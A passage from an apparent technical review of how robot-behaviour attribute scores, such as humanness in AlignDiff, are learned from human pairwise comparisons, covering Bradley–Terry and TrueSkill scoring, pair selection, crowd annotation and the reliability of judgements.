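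Comparisons suit a strength model better because it has to rank thousands of clips, which doesn't require establishing whether any of them is good.

### Equal, neither or skip

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, used both kinds of question to study how a robot arm can show that it is unsure of what it sees. Respondents first watched four animations of the arm approaching an object, named the state each expressed (such as confident or hesitant) and rated its intensity from 1 to 5. They then compared pairs of clips that differed in one feature of the movement, such as the length of the pauses, and said which clip expressed the state more intensely.

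The comparison had four possible answers: one clip, the other clip, "Both appear equally expressive" and "Neither appears expressive". AlignDiff's "equal" covers both of the last two, so two walks that are equally and strikingly human get the same label as two walks with nothing human about them. An answer of "neither" gives some information about the absolute level of expressiveness, which ordinary comparisons do not provide.

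It also matters whether people see no difference or disagree about one, because either can leave a pair without a statistically significant winner. All 55 respondents judged each of the 20 pairs. When the arm approached faster, 25 people found one version more curious and 21 the other. When the arm shivered more, 30 people said that both versions looked equally fearful, 14 chose the larger shiver and 4 the smaller. Neither pair had a significant winner, though 13 of the 20 did. The clearest result was for hesitance, where 54 people chose the version in which the arm drew back more often and one person chose the other.

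*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) let people skip a pair of clips they couldn't tell apart and recorded no ties. This spares people from guessing but loses the information that the two clips look alike.

### Choosing the pairs

Bector and colleagues collected 1,100 answers about 20 pairs. Dong and colleagues gave each pair to only one worker, so to measure agreement they had to ask three of the workers back to label the same 100 pairs. Collecting many answers per pair shows how far people agree and whether one scale fits, while using many pairs gives the strength model data on more of the robot's behaviour.

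Even 4,000 pairs are a tiny sample, because Walker's 3.2 million recorded time steps would make 32,000 separate clips and more than 500 million possible pairs. If a program draws 4,000 pairs at random, nearly nine in ten of the chosen clips will appear in only one pair, and about 60 per cent of the pairs will share no clip with any other. Nobody could fit a separate score to each clip from such data, because comparisons don't connect most of the clips. The method works only if the neural network links the pairs by giving similar movements similar scores.

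Desai and colleagues wanted a score for each motion, so they concentrated their comparisons. They began with 2,000 random settings of the four-legged robot, discarded those that caused collisions or instability, and entered the remaining 670 motions in a modified Swiss-system tournament for each emotion. In a Swiss system, each player meets only some of the others, usually those with similar results so far. Desai and colleagues also eliminated motions along the way. In the first round, each motion was compared with five others, with a different person judging each comparison, and the bottom half dropped out. The survivors had five more comparisons, the bottom half dropped out again, and the remaining quarter had ten more.

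These rounds take about 3,350 comparisons, almost exactly the 3,355 reported, so the reported total seems to be for a single emotion. Giving all 670 motions 20 comparisons each would have taken 6,700. Comparing every pair of motions once would have taken 224,115.

Elimination suits a design tool that has to offer the happiest walks, but it is less suited to attribute scores, because users may ask for any level of the attribute. The motions in the bottom half have only five comparisons each, so their scores are the least certain. A good motion can also be eliminated early by bad luck. A motion with a 70 per cent chance of winning each comparison will lose at least three of its first five about one time in six.

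### How TrueSkill updates a score

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed to rank players of online games, gives each competitor a mean $\mu$, the current best estimate of its score, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the uncertainty of that estimate. Like Thurstone, it assumes that what the judge sees is the score plus normally distributed noise, here with standard deviation $\beta$. When clip W beats clip L, the two means change as follows:

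$$\mu_W \leftarrow \mu_W + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_L \leftarrow \mu_L - \frac{\sigma_L^2}{c}\,v, \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_L^2$$

The factor $v$ measures how surprising the result was. It equals $\phi(t)/\Phi(t)$, where $t = (\mu_W - \mu_L)/c$, $\phi(t)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $t$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $t$. The value of $v$ is close to zero when a strong favourite wins and large when the favourite loses. The update also shrinks both uncertainties. It multiplies $\sigma_W^2$ by $1 - (\sigma_W^2/c^2)\,v\,(v+t)$, and $\sigma_L^2$ by the same expression with $\sigma_L^2$ in place of $\sigma_W^2$.

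By default, a new clip has a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3, and $\beta$ is 4.2. If one new clip beats another, and ties are ignored, their means move to 29.2 and 20.8 and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. If a new clip instead beats an established clip with a mean of 30 and an uncertainty of 2, the new clip's mean rises by 7.5 to 32.5, while the established clip's mean falls by only 0.4 because it is based on many earlier results.

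A tie moves the two means closer together. TrueSkill uses a fixed margin for ties, like Rao and Kupper's threshold. The starting values also prevent scores from growing without limit, as they do in a plain Bradley–Terry fit when answers are unanimous, because a clip that has never lost still starts from 25 and moves by a limited amount after each comparison.

### Letting the model choose

A neural network can help choose the pairs too. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Uni-RLHF. For each method, they collected 100 crowd answers about which of two clips people preferred. In the "disagreement" method, they trained several reward models on 20 random pairs, collected answers for the 40 pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, and repeated the step with 40 more. The "entropy" method was the same except that it chose the pairs whose predicted result was closest to even.

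On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained on randomly chosen pairs scored 43, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. Choosing pairs by disagreement raised the score to 63, but choosing them by entropy raised it only to 45. This may be because the entropy method selects pairs of walks that look identical, which the disagreement method avoids. Every model may correctly predict an even split on such a pair, so people's answers would teach the models little.

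Disagreement also did best on a second task, in a maze, with 64 against 47 for random pairs. That result is less secure because the figures for the random and entropy methods, including their standard deviations, are identical to figures the paper lists for other experiments. The hopping result is encouraging but far from conclusive, since each method had three training runs. Yuan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random pairs did about as well as pairs chosen by more elaborate methods in many tasks.

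### Comparing groups of clips

Hwang and colleagues asked people to compare two groups of clips instead of two single clips. The clips show a simulated robot searching a house for an object while balancing five objectives, including speed, safety and thorough exploration. A list of weights sets how much each objective matters, and the comparisons are used to infer a user's weights. One short search may show little about how cautious a robot is, so each group contains several clips made with the same weights, and the two groups have different weights. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights.

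In a test of the result, participants read a scenario, such as a search that must not wake a child, and chose between a clip made for that scenario and one made for another. They chose the intended clip 55 per cent of the time after 50 ordinary comparisons, which is barely above chance, 65 per cent after 25 comparisons between groups of two, and 59 per cent after ten comparisons between groups of five.

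All three procedures show the user 100 clips, so grouping reduces the number of answers the user gives but not the viewing time. The improvement may not come from grouping alone, because Hwang and colleagues also calculated the weights differently. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the ordinary comparisons and used the group answers as constraints.

These questions were about what the user wants, but the idea could also apply to attributes. The Walker recordings come from 32 policies, which make only 496 pairs. People could compare several clips from one policy with several from another to show which policy looks more human in general. Their answers would be less informative about a single clip, and AlignDiff needs a strength for each clip because a policy that usually walks well may still stumble in some recordings.

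### Who answers

In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, the developers label the attributes once, and each later user only asks for more or less of one. Dong and colleagues also separate labelling from use, but a crowd supplies their labels. In *Promptable Behaviors*, the users answer the comparisons. Twenty-five questions per user are enough because a formula computes each of the five objectives, so the answers only have to show how much each objective matters to the user. Humanness has no such formula, so people have to label it first.

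Crowd workers are cheap but may misunderstand the task. Yuan and colleagues employed about 100 of them, none with experience of robotics or reinforcement learning, and tested three levels of guidance on a simulated left turn in traffic. The researchers first labelled 300 driving clips themselves as a reference. At the first level, workers read only a description of the task. At the second, workers also saw five examples with the experts' reasoning. At the third, the researchers added a filter, mixing in some questions that experts had already answered and discarding labels that fell below a set accuracy. They also checked answers as they arrived and rewrote the description where workers had misread it. Accuracy rose at each level, and the filtered labels agreed with the experts' 98 per cent of the time.

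The worked examples are easy to copy for any attribute, but the filter needs more care. It removes labels because they disagree with experts, which partly explains the 98 per cent. That is reasonable for a left turn, where a worker who prefers the car that crashes has probably misunderstood the question. For humanness, though, a worker who disagrees with the researchers may see the walk differently. Filtering on clear cases, such as a steady walk against a fall, would catch careless workers without imposing the researchers' idea of a natural gait.

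## Scoring behaviour that nobody has judged

A fitted table of scores has no entry for a clip that nobody compared. If a program draws AlignDiff's 4,000 pairs at random, about 25,000 of the 32,000 Walker clips appear in none of them. The trained agent will also produce walks that aren't in the recordings. The strength model has to score both the uncompared clips and these new walks.

Human comparisons are still necessary. Guan and colleagues tried to do without them by training a network to compress each recording of a simulated car changing lanes into a few numbers. Recordings that looked alike got similar numbers, but the numbers didn't put the lane changes in any meaningful order.

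### The ranking function for images

The 2011 function by Parikh and Grauman is the simplest of these designs. A program first describes each image as a list of numbers $x$, containing 512 measurements of its overall layout and, for faces, another 45 numbers that summarise its colours. The score for an attribute is a weighted sum of these numbers, $r(x) = w \cdot x$, and training sets the weights $w$.

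The training data are ordered pairs, in which image $i$ shows more of the attribute than image $j$, and similar pairs, in which both show about the same amount. Finding the weights that satisfy the largest possible number of pairs is computationally intractable, so Parikh and Grauman minimise this quantity instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\Big(\sum \xi_{ij}^2 + \sum \gamma_{ij}^2\Big)$$

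For an ordered pair, $\xi_{ij}$ is the amount by which the gap $w \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_j$ falls short of 1, or zero if the gap is at least 1. For a similar pair, $\gamma_{ij}$ is the size of the gap, which should be zero. The constant $C$ sets how much these errors count relative to the first term, which keeps the weights small. Two images with a gap of exactly 1 are $1/\lVert w\rVert$ apart along the direction of $w$, so smaller weights give a larger margin, which is the distance in that direction between the two images in the closest ordered pair.

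Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one stops falling once the gap reaches 1. Suppose that 75 of 100 judges put A above B and that the weights can produce any gap between them. If we ignore the first term, the squared errors are smallest at a gap of 0.5, while Bradley–Terry gives 1.10. If all 100 judges agree, the gap is near 1, while Bradley–Terry has no finite answer. The scores stay moderate, but a gap no longer gives the odds that a judge picks one image over the other.

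Parikh and Grauman tested the function on outdoor scenes of eight types and photographs of eight celebrities. It correctly ordered 89 per cent of held-out scene pairs and 82 per cent of held-out face pairs. They also trained ordinary classifiers to separate, for example, smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and used each classifier's output as a score. These scores correctly ordered 80 per cent of the scene pairs and 67 per cent of the face pairs. A classifier is trained only to put each image on the correct side of a boundary, not to order the images on the same side.

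The labels make these figures less impressive than they look. One colleague ranked the eight celebrities on each attribute, and every photograph got its subject's rank. So any photograph of the person ranked as smiling most counted as smiling more than any photograph of the person ranked last, whatever their expressions in the two photographs. The test used the same ranks as correct answers, so a function could score well by recognising people instead of smiles.

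In a second test, eighteen people read descriptions that placed an image between others on three attributes ("more smiling than this one, less than that one") and tried to pick out the matching image from three. Their first choice was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the descriptions only stated whether each attribute was present. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

### Adding up a score for each state

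A clip has many states where a photograph has one. Guan and colleagues handle this with a network $f$ that takes a single state $s$ and an attribute $\alpha$ and returns a number. The strength of the attribute in clip $\tau$ is the sum of these numbers over all its states:

$$\zeta(\tau, \alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f(s, \alpha)$$

One network handles all the attributes. It receives the attribute either as an index, which is a list of zeros with a 1 in the attribute's position, or as a sentence embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers that a pre-trained language model produces from a description of the attribute. For each labelled pair, the training program sums the network's outputs over each clip, limits each total to between −20 and 20, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the two totals.

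The limit is for numerical stability, since a gap of 40 already implies odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1. But it also removes differences at the ends of the scale. For example, two clips whose totals would both exceed 20 get the same score, and training can't easily separate them because a small change in the network leaves both totals at the limit. The learned scores do come close to this limit. In the failed trial described earlier, both step-size targets were above 18.

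A sentence embedding could in principle let a user name an attribute that was absent from training. Guan and colleagues used it only in place of the index, and the scores followed the physical quantities in much the same way with either.

The network needed about 200 labelled clips to learn two attributes at once. The labels included the order of the clips, which gives the result for all 19,900 possible pairs, compared with the 4,000 pairs AlignDiff used. A program can supply that order automatically, but people would need roughly 1,250 comparisons per attribute to establish it, even if they never made a mistake.

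### Scoring the whole clip at once

For AlignDiff, Dong and colleagues use a transformer, a network that can combine information from any positions in a sequence. The sequence consists of the clip's states plus one extra element, which gathers information from the whole clip as it passes through the layers. A final layer turns this element into one score per attribute, so a Walker clip gets five scores in a single pass. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry losses for each attribute.

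Dong and colleagues train three such networks and average their outputs, which cancels some of the random differences between them. The average can be any number, so they rescale it:

$$v = \frac{z - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

Here $z$ is the averaged score for a clip, and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores for that attribute across all the robot's recordings. The weakest clip gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

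Each network trains for 3,000 updates of 256 pairs each, or nearly 200 passes through 4,000 labels. Training this long matters because the scores of clips that always win or always lose keep getting more extreme. Rescaling corrects the overall size of the scores but not the change in their relative spacing. Two standard precautions, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off connections during training, should slow this drift.

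### What a sum leaves out

Dong and colleagues criticise the earlier design as short-sighted. They argue that a single step can't show how strong an attribute is, so a network has to take the whole trajectory as input.

A sum ignores order, so shuffling the states of a clip doesn't change the total. For several of Walker's attributes this hardly matters. Average torso height is a sum divided by the number of states, and the distance covered is a sum of speeds. Stride is harder because its definition uses the *largest* distance between the feet. A sum can still come close if the score for each state rises so steeply with that distance that the widest moment contributes most of the total.

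The total score cannot capture rhythm. One walk might have evenly spaced steps, while another alternates quick pairs of steps with pauses. If both contain the same postures and speeds for the same lengths of time, they get the same total, although people might well find the first more human.

The objection is too sweeping, because summed scores tracked even softness, which extends over a stretch of movement, in the plots by Guan and colleagues. But the softness labels came from two speeds, and a state that includes velocities contains much of this information, so the plots cover the kind of attribute that a sum can capture well.

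Their experiment with a simulated arm comes closer to a hard case. The arm imitates a person lifting a heavy object, and one of its attributes is instability. A single state doesn't reveal a tremor, so Guan and colleagues joined five consecutive states into one. This works for a tremor, but the need for it shows that the objection is partly right. At AlignDiff's 30 frames per second, five states last a sixth of a second, while a full walking stride takes about a second. A window long enough to capture rhythm would have to be several times longer.

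The objection is plausible for humanness, but the AlignDiff experiments don't test it either. Dong and colleagues compared their planner with versions of the earlier system, but every method learned from the transformer's scores and was graded with the same scores. Nobody trained a summing network and a transformer on the same human answers and compared their accuracy. That experiment would take little work, since the labels already exist. Shuffling the states of each test clip would be even easier. If the transformer predicted humanness just as well afterwards, it wouldn't be using rhythm.

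### Clips of different lengths

Guan and colleagues allow the two clips in a pair to have different lengths, which distorts scores that are summed over states. Suppose a steady, soft walk scores 0.05 per state. A clip of 100 states then scores 5, and a clip of 200 states showing the same walk scores 10. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this gap into a 99 per cent chance that a judge calls the longer clip softer. If a heavy walk scores −0.05 per state, the longer clip comes out heavier. Summing therefore moves a longer clip's score further from zero, whether the score is positive or negative.

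More training can't remove the effect of length on the score. A repeating walk scores the same at any length only if the scores of its repeated states add up to zero, and soft and heavy walks can't all score zero.

When all training clips have equal length, the comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores. Adding a constant to every state's score raises both clips' totals by the same amount and changes no prediction. When the network later scores a longer clip, the clip's total includes the constant more times, so it depends on a value that the comparisons didn't determine. Predictions on the equal-length training clips don't reveal this problem.

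Length can also mislead the network. If each recording covers the same distance, slower walks have more states, and slower walks tend to be softer. A network could then get many pairs right partly by counting states, and fail when a user wants a short, soft walk. The experiments by Guan and colleagues don't include a test that changes only length. Dividing the total by the number of states would be a simple fix for softness and humanness, but not for an attribute that accumulates, such as distance covered.

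AlignDiff avoids this in training because every clip that people judged has 100 states. But its planner for Walker works with segments of 32 states, and the same network has to score them. A transformer accepts sequences of any length, and its score doesn't automatically shrink when there are fewer states, as a sum does. Still, people judged three seconds of walking, while the network has to score one second, in which a limp or an uneven rhythm may not show.

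### What one extreme clip does to the scale

The lowest and highest recorded scores set the ends of AlignDiff's scale, so a single clip can move other scores. Suppose the ordinary walks have raw humanness scores from −3 to 3. After rescaling, the most awkward walk gets 0, a middling one gets 0.5 and the best gets 1. If we add a recording of the robot falling, with a raw score of −9, the fall gets 0, the most awkward walk rises to 0.5 and the middling one rises to 0.75, although neither walk has changed.

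The data probably include a clip of a fall that loses almost every comparison, because the annotators had to mark a falling robot as less human. The ends of the scale therefore depend on the clips whose scores the comparisons determine least well.

When AlignDiff is given a humanness target of 0.5, both Walker and Humanoid move mainly on one leg, which Dong and colleagues compare to a person with an injured right leg. A user who asked for the middle of the scale would probably expect something better than a limp. The result would fit a scale whose low end has been extended by falls, but the planner may also be partly responsible, since it doesn't always reach the requested level.

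An extreme clip also changes the relative weight of the attributes when a user requests several at once. In the example, the fall doubles the raw range, so the same visible error in humanness counts half as much relative to an error in speed.

Rescaling by rank would prevent this. A humanness of 0.9 would mean that a clip scores higher than 90 per cent of the recordings, and one fall among 32,000 clips would barely affect the others. But equal steps on the scale would then represent equal numbers of recordings rather than equal differences in raw score, and a clip's humanness would depend on which policies supplied the recordings. Setting the ends of the scale at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the raw scores is a reasonable compromise.

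### How many labels the network needs

Dong and colleagues set aside 800 of the 4,000 human-labelled Walker pairs for testing and trained the strength model on some or all of the rest. The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which the model predicted the human answer.

| Attribute | 800 labels | 1,600 labels | 3,200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 91.80 | 91.09 | 92.48 |
| Torso height | 91.41 | 90.54 | 92.68 |
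| Stride length | 82.81 | 83.22 | 83.01 |
| Leg preference | 82.62 | 81.32 | 82.42 |
| Humanness | 79.30 | 84.22 | 87.60 |

Only humanness clearly depends on the number of labels. Cutting the labels from 3,200 to 800 lowers the figure for humanness by 8.3 points and the figure for speed by 0.7. With 800 test pairs, chance alone can move a figure by about a point in either direction, so the small changes in the other rows mean little, but the fall in humanness is much too large to be chance.

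Accuracy for humanness was still improving at 3,200 labels. The last doubling added 3.4 points, so more labels would probably help, though disagreement between people about humanness will somewhat limit the gain. For stride and leg preference, extra labels made no difference, and accuracy stayed about ten points below that for speed, possibly because of the problems with their definitions. A budget for more labels would be better spent on humanness, since the other two attributes need clearer questions first.

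Dong and colleagues attribute the pattern to humanness being the most abstract attribute, which makes it harder for the network to find what distinguishes the clips. The result is also a reason for caution about scripted labels, because a network may need only a few examples to learn a physical quantity that a program can compute. The 200 clips in the earlier system are therefore a poor guide to how many humanness requires.

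The figures are somewhat inflated, because they record the best accuracy each network reached on the test pairs at any point in training. They are also a poor measure of accuracy in the middle of the scale. Suppose three-quarters of the pairs are easy, such as a fall against a steady walk, and the network gets all of these right. If it guesses on the remaining quarter, it still scores 87.5 per cent, almost exactly the figure for humanness. A user who wants to move from 0.6 to 0.7 needs the network to judge close pairs accurately, so accuracy on those pairs should be reported separately. The test clips come from the same 32 policies as the training clips, and a walk from a new policy could be harder to score.

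### Comparing two clips in one network

All these designs score each clip alone and combine the scores only in the loss. A network could instead take both clips as input and predict which one wins. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on a system that rates how well a robot carries out an instruction such as folding a towel. The system uses video instead of simulator states and builds on a pre-trained model that handles both images and text.

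The researchers trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and constructed the comparisons without asking annotators. For example, a successful attempt ranks above a failed one at the same task, and a video ranks above a copy in which part of the action runs backwards. They cut every video to eight frames so that the network couldn't use length as a substitute for quality. Eight frames are suitable for judging whether the towel ends up folded, but in a three-second walk they would leave fewer than three per second, too few to show softness or rhythm.

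In the Bradley–Terry version, the network gave each video its own score. The joint version processed both videos together, so information from one could affect how it processed the other. Liang and colleagues then checked how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new settings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation to the correct one. The Bradley–Terry version reached 0.325 and the joint version 0.643. If there were no tied scores, these figures would correspond to about 66 and 82 per cent of pairs in the right order.

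The Bradley–Terry result is surprisingly weak. A version trained without comparisons reached about 0.3, so comparing separate scores hardly improved the order, though it widened the average gap between successes and failures from 0.08 to 0.24. Liang and colleagues suggest that separate scoring makes less use of the pre-trained model's ability to relate parts of its input, and is more sensitive to how scores line up from one training batch to the next.

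The test doesn't show that a humanness model should compare clips jointly. It graded scores for single videos, which Robometer produces with a separate output that estimates progress through the task. That output is trained on labels that rise steadily from the start of a successful recording to the end. The joint comparisons improved the network that the progress and comparison outputs share, but they didn't produce the scores. A walk has no equivalent label, because it doesn't become more human from the first frame to the last. Without the progress output, a joint network could predict which of two walks looks more human, but it couldn't score either walk alone.

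If a model could only compare two clips at a time, target strengths could not be used directly, because no clip would have a score to compare with a request for 0.9. Ranking the 32,000 Walker clips by comparing every pair would take about 500 million predictions instead of 32,000. The predictions could also be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, in which case users would have no scale on which to request a level.

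Researchers could recover a score for each clip by having the network compare it with a fixed set of reference clips. With 100 references, the Walker collection would need 3.2 million predictions, and a clip predicted to beat 90 of the references would score 0.9. The spacing between scores would depend on which references were chosen. If the network's predictions formed a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the scores would contradict some of those predictions.

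## How reliable judgements of vague attributes are

A strength model learns from the annotators' answers, including their mistakes and disagreements. To measure the disagreement in AlignDiff's labels, Dong and colleagues compared the three returning workers' answers on their 100 shared pairs of Walker clips. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which all three agreed, a strict measure of inter-annotator agreement. For speed and torso height, it also shows the percentage of workers' answers that matched the simulator's measurements.

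| Attribute | All three agree | All three agree, "equal" excluded | Match the simulator | Match the simulator, "equal" excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84 | 99 | 85.55 | 96.96 |
| Torso height | 77 | 91 | 84.25 | 98.16 |
| Stride length | 81 | 93 | – | – |
| Leg preference | 79 | 97 | – | – |
| Humanness | 72 | 86 | – | – |

Workers seldom chose the wrong clip, and much of their disagreement with the simulator comes from answering "equal". The simulator hardly ever measures two walks as exactly equal, so an "equal" answer nearly always counts as a mismatch. This suggests that workers answered "equal" on about 12 per cent of the speed questions and chose the slower clip on fewer than 3 per cent. For torso height, they answered "equal" on about 14 per cent and chose the wrong clip on under 2 per cent.

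Similar arithmetic shows why people disagreed more about humanness than about speed. Suppose the second column leaves out every pair on which at least one person answered "equal", and no pair got three "equals". Then on about 15 of the 100 pairs some people saw a difference in speed and others didn't, and on one pair they chose opposite clips. For humanness the counts are about 16 and 12. The extra disagreement over humanness therefore comes mostly from pairs where everyone saw a difference but people disagreed about which walk looked more human.

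Three annotators can't establish much more than this. With about 84 pairs left after the exclusions, and allowing for chance in which pairs came up, the true humanness figure could be anywhere from 77 to 92 per cent. That range doesn't allow for chance in which annotators came back. Workers who volunteer for a second round may be more careful than the rest. And if one of the three had an unusual idea of a natural gait, that person alone could account for all twelve opposite answers.

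### From group agreement to individual accuracy

It is tempting to convert these percentages into a statement about each judge. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and two possible replies, that each person is right with the same probability $q$ on every pair, and that their errors are independent. All three agree when all are right or all are wrong, which happens with probability

$$q^3 + (1-q)^3$$

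Agreement of 86 per cent then implies that each person is right about 95 per cent of the time, and agreement of 99 per cent implies about 99.7 per cent. Three people guessing at random would still agree on a quarter of the pairs. For humanness, "right" can only mean the answer most people would give, because nobody can check it against a measurement.

The weakest assumption is that every pair is equally hard. Everybody might instead agree on 81 per cent of the pairs, such as a fall compared with a steady walk, and guess on the other 19 per cent. All three would then agree on the easy pairs and a quarter of the hard ones, which is again 86 per cent of all pairs. Average accuracy would be about 91 per cent, but accuracy on the hard pairs would be 50 per cent.

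Errors may not be independent either. If the camera angle hides a limp from all three judges, they will agree and all be wrong.

Having more people judge each pair would show which account is closer to the truth. Ten people who are each right 95 per cent of the time on every pair will split 6–4 or 5–5 on about one pair in a thousand, but if they all guess on the same fifth of the pairs, they will split that closely on about one pair in eight.

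People may give different answers about a clip for at least four reasons: the difference is too small to see, someone isn't paying attention, people mean different things by the word, or the word covers several qualities that don't rise and fall together. Finding out which reason applies is useful because collecting more answers averages out carelessness but doesn't resolve disagreement about what "human" means.

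### Differences too small to see

In psychology, a just noticeable difference is the smallest change that observers detect at least half the time. *Just Noticeable Differences in Visual Attributes* (Yu and Grauman, 2015) applies the idea to photographs of shoes and faces. It cites earlier work on fashion images in which people comparing two pictures on an attribute saw no difference 40 per cent of the time.

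A ranking function almost never gives two images exactly the same score, so a program needs a rule for when two scores are close enough to count as equal. The simplest rule is one threshold for the whole scale, as in the Rao–Kupper model of ties. Yu and Grauman argue that this fails because the smallest difference people can see varies between images, as it does between colours. For each new pair, their method uses how often people could tell apart training pairs with a similar gap in score, and how often they could tell apart training pairs whose images look like the new ones.

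They scored the predictions by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On faces, their method scored 74 and a single threshold scored 64. On shoes, the gap was smaller, with scores of 64 and 60. The single threshold did slightly better on comfort, which they consider perhaps the most subjective of the shoe attributes, and they suspect that noisy labels caused this.

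Judgements of gait are probably uneven in the same way. People may notice a slight hitch in a fluent walk but miss it in a stagger. If so, they might see a change of 0.1 in the humanness target near the top of the scale but not near the bottom, and a designer would do better to offer a few levels that people can tell apart than a continuous slider.

Yu and Grauman also treated some split votes as evidence that people could not see a difference. For faces, they labelled a pair "equal" when the same number of people answered "more" and "less". That is reasonable for attributes like baldness, where they expected consensus, but not for humanness, where an even split may reflect real disagreement.

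### Careless answers

Online studies lose many participants to attention checks. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) collected answers about driving clips from 259 people and kept 146 after filtering. To pass, participants had to strongly prefer a normal drive to a crash, and another normal drive to one in which the car ran a red light, and report extreme confidence in their answers. The 44 per cent who were excluded therefore probably include some people who paid attention but reported less confidence.

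Carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement in AlignDiff's test. The same three people judged the same pairs on speed and humanness. Someone clicking at random would do so on both questions, but the three almost never contradicted one another on speed. In the larger crowd, when workers chose a clip on speed, they chose the wrong one only 3 per cent of the time. Random clicks are right half the time, so they can make up at most about 6 per cent of those answers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10 per cent of answers being random in their reward model.

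Repeating a question can identify inconsistent workers without excluding those who have an unusual but steady idea of the attribute, as a question with a known answer might. Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, hid three repeats among the 50 images that each worker labelled, and excluded workers who didn't answer them consistently. For pairs of clips, the repeat should swap left and right, because otherwise a worker who always clicks "left" will also pass.

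### One word, several meanings

Kovashka and Grauman tested whether people who read the same definition apply it in the same way. They chose twelve words, including "ornate", "open" and "comfortable", and showed every worker a dictionary definition but no example pictures. For "ornate", workers read that ornate things have an intricate shape or complex patterns. One worker said that a boot with a camouflage print wasn't ornate, because nothing had been added to it. Another called a flower-printed rubber boot ornate because the pattern stood out.

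Judges also interpret "human-like" differently when they assess movement. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers pairs of videos in which a video-game character crossed a level to reach a target. A person controlled one character and an AI agent controlled the other. The researchers asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world. One judge rejected a character because a real person would be badly hurt by jumping from that height. Another took bumping into a wall as a sign that a character was human, because players do that when they look away from the screen.

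Of the 53 such explanations the researchers went through, two were clearly about real-world movement, 11 were clearly about how people play games, and 40 could have been either. The researchers suspect that earlier questions about gaming experience had led people to think about how people play games, although the wording asked about real-world movement. "Human" is similarly ambiguous for Walker, which has no arms. It could mean a walk that looks like a person's, or the walk a person would adopt with Walker's body.

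Judges also disagreed about what the same feature indicated. Milani and colleagues separated the judges who picked the human player more than 80 per cent of the time from the rest. Both groups mentioned smoothness about equally often, but the accurate judges more often cited smooth movement as a sign of a human, while the others more often cited it as a sign of a machine. If researchers pool such answers, a smoother walk will gain votes from some judges and lose votes from others.

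The same vote total can arise because judges are unsure or because they use different criteria. If 60 of 100 judges say walk A looks more human than walk B, every judge may be unsure and have a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. Alternatively, 60 may judge by posture and always choose A, while 40 judge by rhythm and always choose B. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking the same people again a few weeks later. About 52 per cent will repeat their answer in the first case, and everybody will in the second.

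### Several qualities in one score

Even a single judge with a settled idea of humanness may be weighing several things at once. AlignDiff's humanness scale for the Walker robot seems to be an example. At a target of 0.9 the robot runs much like a person, at 0.5 it has a one-legged limp, and at 0.1 it barely moves its legs and takes small, broken steps.

The robot limps at 0.5, but a person with an injured leg still moves like a person, so it is hard to say what quality has been halved. The main change from 0.9 to 0.5 is in how evenly the robot uses its legs, while from 0.5 to 0.1 it is in how far they move. The limp may have ended up in the middle because the robot falls at the bottom of the scale, but that wouldn't explain why a limp and a shuffle belong on the same scale. Workers comparing the two have to weigh symmetry against step length without any weights from the definition.

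In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged how human-like a robot's letter-tracing was and rated how much they thought different factors had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, stroke position averaged 3.7, stroke sequence 3.6, force 3.5 and speed 2.8. The ratings for each factor varied by about a point from person to person. People don't always know what influenced them, so these averages are a rough guide to the real weights, but they make it unlikely that "human-like" refers to one visible property.

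The weights can also shift from pair to pair, so even one careful judge can give circular answers.

### What disagreement does to the scores

Suppose walk A beats walk B on speed, and B beats C, each by a 75 per cent majority. Each majority gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.10, so the raw speed scores cover a range of 2.20. If the majorities for humanness are only 60 per cent, each gap is 0.41 and the raw scores cover a range of 0.81. The raw scores therefore preserve the difference in agreement between the two attributes.

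Rescaling to 0–1 turns both sets of scores into 0, 0.5 and 1, so a user can't tell that one scale represents much weaker agreement than the other. If someone raises the target from 0 to 1 and the robot obeys perfectly, the model predicts that 90 per cent of people will notice the robot going faster but only 69 per cent will say that it looks more human. Publishing that percentage beside each scale would require no extra work.

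A 69 per cent majority for A over C is expected if judges share one scale and are merely unsure. If instead 60 per cent of them rank the walks A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them C, B, A, then 60 per cent prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. About two hundred answers comparing A with C would usually be enough to tell 69 per cent from 60.

Random clicking has a milder effect. If a tenth of the answers are random, a majority of 75 per cent falls to 72.5 and one of 95 falls to 90.5. The score gap implied by the first majority shrinks by about an eighth and that implied by the second by nearly a quarter. Because the gaps shrink by different proportions, rescaling doesn't fully correct the error. If walk A beats B by the smaller majority and B beats C by the larger, B's rescaled score moves from 0.73 to 0.70. An error of that size hardly matters when 40 per cent of users would put the walks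 in the reverse order.

### Clearer definitions

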